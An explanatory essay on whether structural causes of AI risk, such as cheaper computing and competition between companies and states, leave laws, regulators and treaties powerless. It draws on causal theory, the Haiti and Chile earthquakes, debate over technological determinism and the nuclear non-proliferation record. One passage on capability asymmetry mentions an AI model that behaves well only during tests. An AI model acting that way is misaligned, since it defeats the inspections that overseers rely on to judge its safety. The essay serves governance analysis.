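# Whether structural causes of AI risk rule out institutional remedies

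## What it means for a structural cause to rule out a remedy

AI governance is the attempt to limit harm from artificial intelligence through laws, regulators, treaties and binding company policies. Most disputes in the field are about which rules to adopt. A more basic objection is that no rule will help, because the harm comes from conditions that nobody controls: computing gets cheaper, companies and states compete, and AI systems may become too capable for people to supervise. On this argument, the cause is independent of institutions, so institutions cannot prevent the harm. The premise is often plausible, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what "independent" and "cannot prevent" mean.

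A structural cause is a condition that shapes what many actors can do, or what they gain by doing it, whoever they are. The price of computing and rivalry between two states are structural causes because they persist even when a company head or defence minister is replaced. An institution is a lasting set of rules with people who apply them, such as a law, a regulator, a treaty or a company's binding policy. An institutional remedy is an action by an institution meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Foreclosure is the state in which no institutional remedy available in time would noticeably change the harm. A law that would have worked ten years earlier but would not work now is not available in time. What counts as noticeable depends on the stakes, since even a small cut in the chance of a catastrophe, from 10 per cent to 9, could justify a great deal of regulation.

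In AI, the usual candidate for a structural cause is capability scaling, the regular improvement of models as developers put more computing, more data and better methods into them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two trends make a given capability cheaper without any one developer deciding to make it so. Chips deliver more operations per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency rises, so better methods reach the same capability with less compute. If the price of an operation and the number of operations needed both halve, the cost of reproducing an older model falls to a quarter. Smaller groups can therefore do later what only a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) can do this year, and a legal threshold fixed at a number of operations becomes less effective. The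 trend would continue if a single company stopped, but that leaves open what a regulator could do about the harm.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short Lawfare article. Writers at the time divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels identify only the last step in a causal chain, and so direct policy towards that step through more careful engineering, tighter access and punishment for culprits. Their counterexample is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. The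 trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a mechanism but proves little about what caused the war.

A change in one agent's behaviour would have made harm from misuse or an accident much less likely, but it would have left a structural risk at roughly the same level. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than who set it off.

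This does not rule out institutional remedies, because the counterfactual concerns one agent at a time and institutions act on many agents at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that structural causes call for such remedies. Where a situation pushes everyone towards risk, they wrote, shifting behaviour in a coordinated way is "often the most, and sometimes the only, effective policy direction". Their domestic example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Hiring better engineers would have helped somewhat, but liability rules that bind every company would have changed the pressure itself.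 The obstacle to such rules, according to the article, is that regulators are short of money and expertise. The obstacle is larger between states, because no authority stands above them.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a colleague, argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than a category that only some risks belong to. It follows that nobody can measure what share of AI risk is "structural" and dismiss that share as beyond remedy. The post also separates two directions of causation. Structure can cause an AI risk, as when competition leads a developer to skimp on safety. AI can also change structure and so cause a harm that doesn't have to involve any AI system directly. For example, better data processing might let states find one another's nuclear launchers, which would weaken deterrence and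 make war more likely. A rule for AI developers can directly address skimping on safety, but in the nuclear case arms control may do more good than anything an AI regulator could order.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes three categories: antecedent structural causes, antecedent AI system causes, and deleterious feedback loops. Judging by their names, the first two seem to match the same two directions, and the third adds a loop between them, in which competition speeds up deployment, which then intensifies competition. Loops matter for remedies because the problem gets worse the longer a remedy is delayed. Kilian nonetheless ends by recommending resilient institutions and adaptive governance.

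*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) comes closer to ruling out a remedy, because it places the structural cause inside the organisations meant to supply one. It argues that AI companies may be prone to drift towards failure however capable their systems become, even without negligence or malice. A company can complete every evaluation and red-teaming exercise (a staged attack on its own system) and still drift, because the drift happens through those processes. But the paper ends with recommendations, which make sense only if some remedies are not subject to the drift.

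### Independence and foreclosure

The inference is easier to check in symbols. Let S be the structural cause, H the harm, and i any remedy available in time, counting doing nothing as i₀. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(i) when somebody sets i from outside, rather than observing that i is in force.

- Independence: S stays the same whatever i is chosen, so P(S | do(i)) = P(S | do(i₀)) for every i.
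- Foreclosure: P(H | S, do(i)) ≈ P(H | S, do(i₀)) for every i.

The institutional effect of a remedy is how much it reduces the probability of harm while the structural cause remains in place, P(H | S, do(i₀)) − P(H | S, do(i)). If the harm can vary in size, expected loss replaces probability. Foreclosure means that every available remedy has an institutional effect close to zero.

The definition of independence does not include H, which suggests that independence cannot settle anything about H. An invented case confirms this. Suppose that cheap computing is certain to arrive under any law, that the harm is 40 per cent likely if governments do nothing, and that a licensing rule lowers that probability to 10 per cent. Independence holds exactly, and the institutional effect is 30 percentage points.

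The inference would be valid with one further premise, that a remedy can affect the harm H only by changing S. A remedy that cannot change S would then leave H unchanged. But this premise is a strong claim, because it implies that once the structural cause is in place, nothing else within an institution's reach affects how likely or how bad the harm is. Anyone who argues from structure to the futility of governance has to defend that claim, and evidence that S is beyond control does not support it.

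On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, which he surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, X causes Y if Y would change under an intervention on X, meaning a change to X that affects Y only through X. The intervention doesn't have to be one that people can carry out. For example, friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, though nobody can move the plates. So something can be a cause even if people can't manipulate it, and their inability to manipulate it doesn't show whether the same effect has other causes that they can manipulate.

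On this account, the size of a causal effect also depends on background circumstances. The effect of changing X from x′ to x in background B is the value Y takes under do(x) in B minus the value it takes under do(x′) in B, and this difference can vary between backgrounds. Laws and their enforcement are part of the background of a structural cause, so the same fall in the price of computing can have a large effect on harm under one set of rules and a small effect under another. Omissions also count as causes. A gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, because watering it would have changed the outcome. By the same standard, a missing regulation can be a cause of a harm that also has a structural cause.

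Foreclosure resembles the idea of necessity in the philosophy of history. In *Historical contingency* (1997), Yemima Ben-Menahem treats necessity as a matter of degree. The less sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more necessary and the less contingent it is. Necessity therefore differs from causality, since an event can have causes and still depend on details that might have been different. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, uses the same idea and pictures possible histories as lines that start close together. Even if each line is fully deterministic, the lines can spread apart, so that a small early difference produces a large later one, or they can converge on the same end. Only convergence counts as inevitability. Technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and largely fixes what societies become, requires this kind of convergence,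 and showing that every step in the history of AI had a cause is not enough to establish it.

A structural cause rules out institutional remedies when the outcome would be much the same whatever institutions chose to do. Insensitivity to other conditions is not enough, because an outcome might depend little on who runs a laboratory but heavily on whether anyone inspects it.

The answer also depends on how one describes the outcome. Bakaiev, in a thesis on counterfactual history, notes that a European war at some point in the early twentieth century had many redundant causes, while a war that began on 28 July 1914 had fewer. The more specific the description, the less overdetermined the event. Perhaps no law can change whether somebody eventually builds a system that can help to design a pathogen, but a law may still affect whether such a system contributes to an epidemic before laboratories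 have learned to screen for the pathogen. Arguments for foreclosure tend to seem plausible because of the vague description and alarming because of the specific one, so it helps to specify the date and size of H before asking how a remedy would affect it.

### Two earthquakes

Earthquakes are indisputably independent of institutions, but they show that a cause can be independent in this way without ruling out institutional remedies. *M 7.0*, the US Geological Survey's page on the Haitian earthquake of 12 January 2010, gives a magnitude of 7.0 and a depth of 13 kilometres. For the Chilean earthquake of 27 February, the agency's *Earthquake Summary Map* (2010) gives a magnitude of 8.8, a depth of 22.9 kilometres and at least 523 deaths from the shaking and the tsunami. The Chilean earthquake released roughly 500 times as much energy, yet Haiti's government counted more than 316,000 dead or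 missing. DesRoches, Comerio and colleagues note in *Overview of the 2010 Haiti Earthquake* that this number is much disputed and that estimates start at 70,000, which is still more than 130 times the Chilean toll.

No institution caused either earthquake or could have stopped it. One difference between the two countries was their buildings. Haiti had a building code, but DesRoches and colleagues describe it as outdated, rarely used and not enforced. With no one to apply it, the code was hardly an institution in the sense above. In Chile, according to Energy Daily, successive governments had pushed for robust construction since the magnitude 9.5 earthquake of 1960, and the risk-modelling firm EQECAT credited the adoption and enforcement of earthquake-resistant building practices with limiting the damage.

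The two disasters differed in many other ways. The Haitian epicentre was 25 kilometres from Port-au-Prince, a metropolitan area of about three million people. The Chilean rupture was largely offshore, and ITC's *Event summary* puts Concepción about 100 kilometres from the epicentre and Santiago about 330. The Chilean earthquake was also deeper, which weakened the shaking at the surface. A seismologist explained in Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti* that giant earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, which are less likely to knock down walls. Soft ground under parts of Port-au-Prince amplified the shaking. Chileans also had more recent experience of large earthquakes, with 13 of magnitude 7 or more since 1973, whereas the earthquakes that had previously wrecked Port-au-Prince were in the eighteenth century.

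The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Chile’s building codes getting too much credit?* argues that building quality saved lives, but that Chileans, with eleven times the income of Haitians, would have lived in sturdier houses even without a building code.

Woodward's distinction between observing and intervening shows why this objection is serious. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and brings storms, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring a storm. Wealth might drive both codes and survival in the same way. The Christian Science Monitor's *A study in contrasts* raises the possibility that part of wealth's effect may still pass through institutions, since richer governments can afford to enforce codes. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these routes.

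Comparing buildings within Haiti gives somewhat stronger evidence. DesRoches and colleagues report that nearly all the severe damage and collapses occurred in buildings constructed without regard for earthquakes, and that most well-built buildings with a seismic design did not collapse. The earthquake and the national income were the same for all of them. Owners of the better buildings may have had more money and firmer ground, so this comparison is also confounded, but engineers also know how a reinforced column keeps a roof up. For the same shaking, a building's design affects how many people die, and enforcing a building code is one way to change design. The number of Chilean survivors who owed their lives to the code is unknown. But if it is large enough to notice, the inference from independence to foreclosure fails, even if the code explains only part of the gap between the countries.

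The example fits AI less well in two respects. First, Chile's building rules exist largely because the country has frequent earthquakes. They are an endogenous institution, one that exists, or takes the form it does, because of the conditions it is credited with changing. Such an institution can have a real effect, but its record is little evidence of whether a country without that history would have built it. Second, companies and states react to regulation, and some AI systems may as well, whereas a geological fault does not react to a building code.

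### Where a remedy can act and how it can fail

A remedy can act on the cause, on the path from the cause to the harm, or on the damage afterwards. Nobody can act on the cause of an earthquake, but building codes act on the path and rescue services act on the damage. MPR News' *Tale of two quakes* (2010) counted a robust emergency response among Chile's advantages, while Haiti had no contingency plan for earthquakes. For AI, a limit on the supply of advanced chips would act on the cause, required tests before release would act on the path, and a duty to report incidents and compensate victims would act on the damage.

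A remedy that acts on the cause contradicts the premise that the cause is independent of institutions. For example, if chip controls slow capability scaling, then scaling depends partly on institutions. A remedy that acts on the path from cause to harm, or on the damage, can make the conclusion false even if the premise is true. If the harm would be irreversible and total, as human extinction would be, no remedy could act on the damage, so the case for governance rests only on the cause and the path.

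Any of these remedies can fail in four main ways in the relevant areas of AI policy. Some come too late. A strict building code adopted in Haiti in 2009 would have applied to new construction, but not to the concrete-block houses already standing in Port-au-Prince.

Other remedies meet with evasion. Woodward's entry describes two causal structures that could explain this. In one, X affects Y both directly and through an intermediate variable, and the two effects cancel, so no intervention on X changes Y. A rule that makes domestic laboratories safer but drives the riskiest work abroad could have no net effect for this reason. The other structure is redundancy. A gene complex produces a trait, and when a geneticist switches it off, a dormant complex takes over and produces the same trait. Similarly, when one developer pauses, a rival may train an equivalent model. But the trait disappears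 if the geneticist disables both complexes. A remedy that does nothing when it binds one actor may likewise do a lot when it binds all of them, so the failure of one company's restraint is weak evidence against a law.

A remedy can also fail because the people who apply it cannot observe what they govern. Before 2010, Haiti had no seismic network, and its only hazard map was out of date and too coarse to use. With AI, this problem is capability asymmetry, the gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can check. An inspector who cannot tell a safe model from one that behaves well only during tests will approve both.

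Finally, the remedy may never be adopted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that new norms and institutions require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish those who cross them. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. Both sides can sincerely hold that view and still prepare to build the weapons.

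Structural causes threaten institutional remedies most directly by preventing their adoption. Independence as defined above means that remedies leave S unchanged, but S may well determine which remedies are available. Rivalry between states, for example, can prevent a treaty from being adopted without making it any less effective if adopted. This is a stronger argument for foreclosure than one based only on the origin of the harm, but it is an argument about politics, and its conclusion is a matter of degree. A treaty that would halve a risk and has a one in ten chance of adoption lowers that risk by 5 per cent in expectation, which is worth having if the harm is large enough.

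## The claim that AI's course is already fixed

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that nobody can prevent the automation of the whole economy. The essay appears on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about that automation. It argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled which technologies people will build, and roughly in what order and how. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. This is strict technological determinism, which requires possible histories to converge.

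The essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs. Mechanize gains if talented people decide that refusing to work on full automation would change nothing, so it has a commercial reason to promote the argument. This interest is a reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't show that any step is wrong.

### From the telephone to full automation

The argument begins with dependencies between inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies a tech tree, and they hold that people discover it rather than design it. Their main evidence is independent invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters now use for aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet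 engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such coincidences were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

Barnett and colleagues note that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids, used currency and the concept of zero, and lived under a monarch with a nobility, tax officials and a standing army. The researchers explain these similarities by arguing that a problem often has only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved an eye with a lens, an iris and a retina.

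Their one AI example is GPT-4. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after this precondition was met.

Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation held back nuclear power in the United States, but they say this was easy because coal, gas and dams could supply the same electricity at a similar price. They expect restraint to fail when a technology offers something irreplaceable, as they think happened with nuclear weapons. They add that Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism, that smugglers carried British machine designs abroad despite an export ban, and that American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human cloning is harder to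 fit into their argument, but they reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of abstention proves little.

The last step in the argument is from AI in general to AI that replaces workers altogether. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, and that any country that refuses to replace workers this way will quickly fall far behind.

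Barnett and colleagues deny only that humanity can forgo a transformative technology entirely, and allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". But full automation depends on how the technology is used. A law might require a licensed doctor to approve every prescription long after a machine could write better ones. The existence of autonomous agents would lead to the automation of virtually all jobs only if rules of this kind did not last, and the essay's historical examples are mostly about whether people could keep a technology from being invented or from spreading.

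### What the parallels show

Independent invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never lived, Americans would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But Bell and Gray filed at the same patent office, under a law that offered the winner a monopoly, so the coincidence can't show what would have happened without patents. Changing one agent is different from changing a rule that binds all of them. Several of the essay's examples of failed restraint have the same limitation, because Britain and the United States each tried to control something that people in other countries were free to copy or develop.

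The GPT-4 example covers a single interval, and its starting point depended on earlier decisions. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago points to decisions that sped AI up. Google published the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have earned more, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and governance, suggests in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that neural networks may have arrived decades late because early funding and attention went to a rival approach, symbolic AI. Nobody can say how much each decision mattered, since someone else might have done the same a little later. But if dates can move by years or decades, the short wait for GPT-4 after 2020 doesn't show that its date was fixed.

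The Aztec comparison has a factual problem. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago points out that Mesoamericans knew the wheel and put it on toys, but used no carts, even though the Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them over sixty miles long. This is often explained by a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers, correctly, that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, but that doesn't show whether a wheelbarrow would have been worthwhile on the paths that most porters used. He also cites Roman concrete, a technique that builders lost for nearly two thousand years. The wheels that fill Mexico City today came from Europe, so a determinist can't use them as evidence that a separate society would have made the same invention.

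Even where the parallel holds, it doesn't fully support the essay's claim. Mesopotamian scribes were writing some two thousand years before the earliest known writing in Mesoamerica, so two societies can arrive at the same technology many centuries apart. If a government is worried about a harm in the next twenty years, convergence that loose determines almost nothing about whether the harm will occur in that time.

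The choice of which societies to count also matters. In *No True Scotland*, Maas rejects five tests that people use to decide which past societies were properly technological: familiar trappings such as monuments and armies, lasting art, moral achievement, resilience against rivals, and contribution to the industrial revolution. The first test makes the argument circular, because anyone who counts only societies with monuments and armies will find that they all converged on monuments and armies. The record is also biased towards what survives. In the second century, the Kushan people built wooden towers of 400 to 700 feet near modern Peshawar, but lightning burned them down completely. Maas wants historians to admit evidence from any complex society before deciding how much weight to give it.

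Maas takes the test of contribution to the industrial revolution most seriously. On this view, advanced by the economist Robert Heilbroner, capitalism pulls technical change along a path as ancient economies did not, so we can learn little about modern firms from the choices of the Maya. Maas replies that scholars still disagree about whether coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement caused the industrial revolution, and so can't say which earlier choices led towards it. The difficulty remains, because modern competition may well be harsher, and Maas himself grants that we can learn more from recent cases. But a determinist who discards premodern evidence on these grounds also has to discard the case of the Aztecs.

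### How competition could fix a course

The parallels lack a mechanism that would push societies back onto the same path when they leave it. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the article on structural risk with Zwetsloot, proposed one in 2015 and called it military-economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies, some of which make them richer or stronger in war. Societies that adopt these technologies then conquer or outgrow those that don't, or frighten them into doing the same. Eventually, nearly every surviving society has the technologies, even if many people in each would have preferred to do without them.

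Dafoe added the qualification that determinism describes the world over long periods better than it describes one town or company over a few years. In a small enough setting, people's choices about a technology can persist because competition has not yet had time to eliminate them.

What counts as a long period depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that adopts a technology gains 2 per cent on the other every year. After ten years it is 22 per cent larger, a gap the other can tolerate. After a hundred years it is about seven times as large and could probably dominate its neighbour. If the yearly gain is 20 per cent instead, the adopter is six times as large after only ten years. Barnett and colleagues expect very rapid growth from advanced AI. If they are right, institutions have much less time under the scope condition than they had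 with earlier technologies.

The mechanism has two other limits, neither of which depends on speed. Societies that refuse a useful technology fall behind, but those that adopt it with conditions need not. A country that spends a twentieth of its gains from AI on inspecting AI systems will still grow faster than a country without AI. Only rules that use up a large share of those gains come under strong pressure. Whether a safety rule can last therefore depends partly on how much it costs, which is a better guide than whether the technology is "inevitable".

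The mechanism also needs rivals. If every state able to build a technology agrees not to and can check on the others, no adopter remains to outgrow the rest. Kulveit, replying to Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, complains that Mechanize's essay ignores the possibility that humanity could become better coordinated, and says that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose its path through the tech tree. Competition between AI companies and between states is strong now, and neither Dafoe's theory nor Kulveit's reply shows how likely an agreement is, though the theory does identify which conditions an institution would have to change.

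### Technologies that people declined or replaced

Drago mainly objects that nobody could prove the Mechanize claim false. If people decline to build something, its defenders can say that it offered no decisive advantage, and if somebody builds it later, they can say that it was always coming. He is partly right. Physicists could estimate the power of an atomic bomb before anyone had built one, so people can sometimes identify an "overwhelming advantage" in advance. But Barnett and colleagues set no threshold for it, nor a date by which an inevitable technology must have appeared. They dismiss one generation without cloning as too short and don't say how many generations would be enough. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier defence of the same thesis, concedes that convincing proof would require running history again and getting the same result.

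Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Wind and solar power once cost far more than coal, but governments subsidised them because they foresaw the damage from fossil fuels. Drago now judges wind and solar competitive on cost. The economics depends on the learning curve, the tendency of a product to get cheaper as makers gain experience. If the cost falls by a fifth with each doubling of total output, ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of its starting level. A temporary subsidy can therefore have a permanent effect, since the product may no longer need support by the time the subsidy ends.

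This weakens the claim about substitutes. Barnett and colleagues treat a cheap alternative as a given condition that makes restraint easy, but in the energy case governments helped to create the alternative. On the other hand, solar panels did not prevent the age of coal, because they arrived after more than a century of burning it. They also supply the same product as coal plants, electricity.

Drago wants developers to repeat the feat with AI that assists people instead of replacing them. This is harder because assistive tools have to compete with machines that don't need a worker, and the makers of those machines also improve with experience. He argues that individual users outnumber corporate buyers and would give the makers of assistive tools faster feedback, but he has no data showing that this would be enough. He also admits that the opportunity may close, because people who have lost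 their wages can't buy tools. He has a commercial interest as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI aligned to individual users.

Maas has assembled a longer list of delayed and abandoned technologies. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills, though they were profitable, because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The Verfassungsblog essay also describes military projects that governments gave up, including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb design about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Treaties ended weather-control programmes from the Vietnam era, and most states that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme abandoned it.

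Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were never built get less notice than those that were. When historians do find such a case, they tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. It is also possible to make the opposite error and credit a cultural choice when the cause was technical. Maas reports that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and lost it because buyers found petrol engines more masculine and better suited to touring, but weak batteries may explain much of that loss. We can't use a list of candidates like this one to estimate how often people turned down something that would have given them a large advantage, and only cases of that kind directly contradict Mechanize. The list does show that treaty commitments, public pressure and quarrels between ministries have stopped technologies, so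 technical failure isn't the only cause.

Maas doesn't conclude that restraining AI would be easy. Past projects were easier to restrain when any payoff was distant and uncertain, there was nothing to sell along the way, and a single institution controlled the work. AI companies sell products at every stage, and many organisations build AI. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, the version of his essay for an effective altruism forum, he says that restraint deserves study, but not that he already thinks it is warranted.

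### How quickly people adopt AI

Even an invention that is certain to happen can take a long time to change anything. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds on this point by distinguishing the invention of methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Adoption can go only as fast as organisations change. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies will have time to notice harms and adapt, and they prefer policies that make society more resilient over policies that try to keep the technology in few hands.

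Adoption data from 2026 mostly fit this account. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites responses to a Census question in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. According to MIT Sloan (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, so some part of the process between writing code and releasing the product was still taking time.

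Capability has moved much faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, before a correction that cut recent values by up to a fifth. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, was at least 16 hours, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Adoption has kept pace inside one AI company, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure is self-reported, and merged code is not the same as finished research. Even so, the reported change took little more than a year, and it happened in the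 kind of organisation where dangerous capabilities would appear first.

When harm spreads with adoption, as it would if hospitals relied on faulty diagnostic systems or employers replaced clerks, regulators have the time to act that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Slow adoption by everyone else does not protect against a few criminals misusing a model, or against a system causing damage while its developer is still testing it.

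### Arrival, date, order and use

"The future of AI is fixed" can mean four different things, and each would defeat a different group of remedies.

| What may be fixed | How far the evidence supports this | Remedies that would fail if it were fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the technology arrives | Plausible where the advantage is large and rivals can't coordinate | Permanent bans |
| When it arrives | Weak: dates have moved by decades or more | Moratoria, limits on computing |
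| Whether it arrives before its safeguards | Weak: many sequences are possible | Funding safeguards early, requiring them before release |
| How people use it | Weak, and Barnett and colleagues allow for regulation | Licensing, liability, taxes and transfers |

If only AI's arrival is fixed, permanent bans fail but the other remedies in the table remain possible. *Are Technologies Inevitable*, an essay on innovation policy, similarly concludes that major paradigms turn up sooner or later, but that policy is likely to have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies. Mechanize's own position also assumes that the date can change. Barnett and colleagues urge readers to hasten automation because it could bring medical cures and great wealth sooner, which makes sense only if effort can change the date. They object to delay because too much would be lost, which doesn't show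 that delay is impossible.

The dependencies in the tech tree fix the order of some pairs of inventions but leave the order of others open. Suppose that a dangerous tool requires one earlier discovery and a safeguard against it requires another. Six sequences of the four inventions meet both requirements, and in three of them the safeguard comes before the tool. Drago's version is that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Researchers use the term "differential technological development" for the attempt to favour safeguards. This approach is limited in AI because some safeguards may require experiments on the system they are meant to control. Such safeguards can't be developed before the system exists, but a regulator can still require them before the system is released.

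Changing when a technology arrives is useful mainly when it also changes the technology's timing relative to others. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 2030 and a working safeguard in 2034, and each year between them carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk is about 19 per cent. Pausing all research for two years would delay both and leave the four-year gap unchanged. But if governments delay the capability by two years and fund the safeguard well enough to get it a year early, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk falls to 5 per cent, even though the capability still arrives.

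How AI is used matters most for the harm closest to Mechanize's own business, the loss of human wages. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. In another post that Drago quotes, Mechanize replies that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale and would share out the gains of automation too. People who regard full automation as inevitable are therefore counting on an institutional remedy to make it bearable. Drago doubts that states would keep paying citizens whose work they no longer needed, and points to oil-rich states whose rulers profit while their people suffer. He and Mechanize disagree about whether the remedy would last, which the inevitability of the technology doesn't settle. *Human Agency at Stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong,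 also accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what curtails human agency.

Remedies that regulate how AI is used cannot protect against a system that could kill everyone before any regulator had ruled on its purpose. Delay would help only if somebody found a working safeguard in the meantime. Maas concludes in the Verfassungsblog essay that the less likely anyone is to make advanced AI safe, the stronger the case for never building it. If no safeguard is possible and such a system is certain to be built, institutions can only postpone the harm. Without a safeguard, preventing it depends on whether the states and companies able to build one could agree not to, and keep to the agreement.

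## Treaties on nuclear weapons and ozone

Two treaties with almost universal membership require states to give up something useful. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, is meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both treaties face the same structural cause, which is that no world government can make states comply. States therefore have to rely on their own power and on what they can learn about each other, and any of them may lose out by keeping a promise that others break.

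### The nuclear record

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that without an agreement to ban nuclear tests, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He feared that as many as 25 countries could have the weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

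The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states Kennedy feared and today's nine doesn't measure what the NPT achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and the one that states signed less than five months later still allowed underground tests. He may also have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, so Kennedy's fear was reasonable, but a state can consider a programme without seriously wanting a bomb.

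The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. These members must also accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each state's declared uranium and plutonium against measurements, camera footage and dust samples. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to notice within a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a member. The agency then drew up an optional additional protocol that gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared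 activity.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea left the treaty in its first 50 years and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under its safeguards. That record is impressive, but it leaves out India, Pakistan and Israel, which were among the countries that most wanted a bomb and never joined the treaty.

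North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the many people who cite this as proof that the treaty failed overlook one of its main functions, detecting violations. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that can make such an agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, timely detection, and a response. The inspectors gave other governments 14 years' warning of the first test, but sanctions, a 1994 deal and years of talks did not stop North Korea, and no state was willing to go to war over it.

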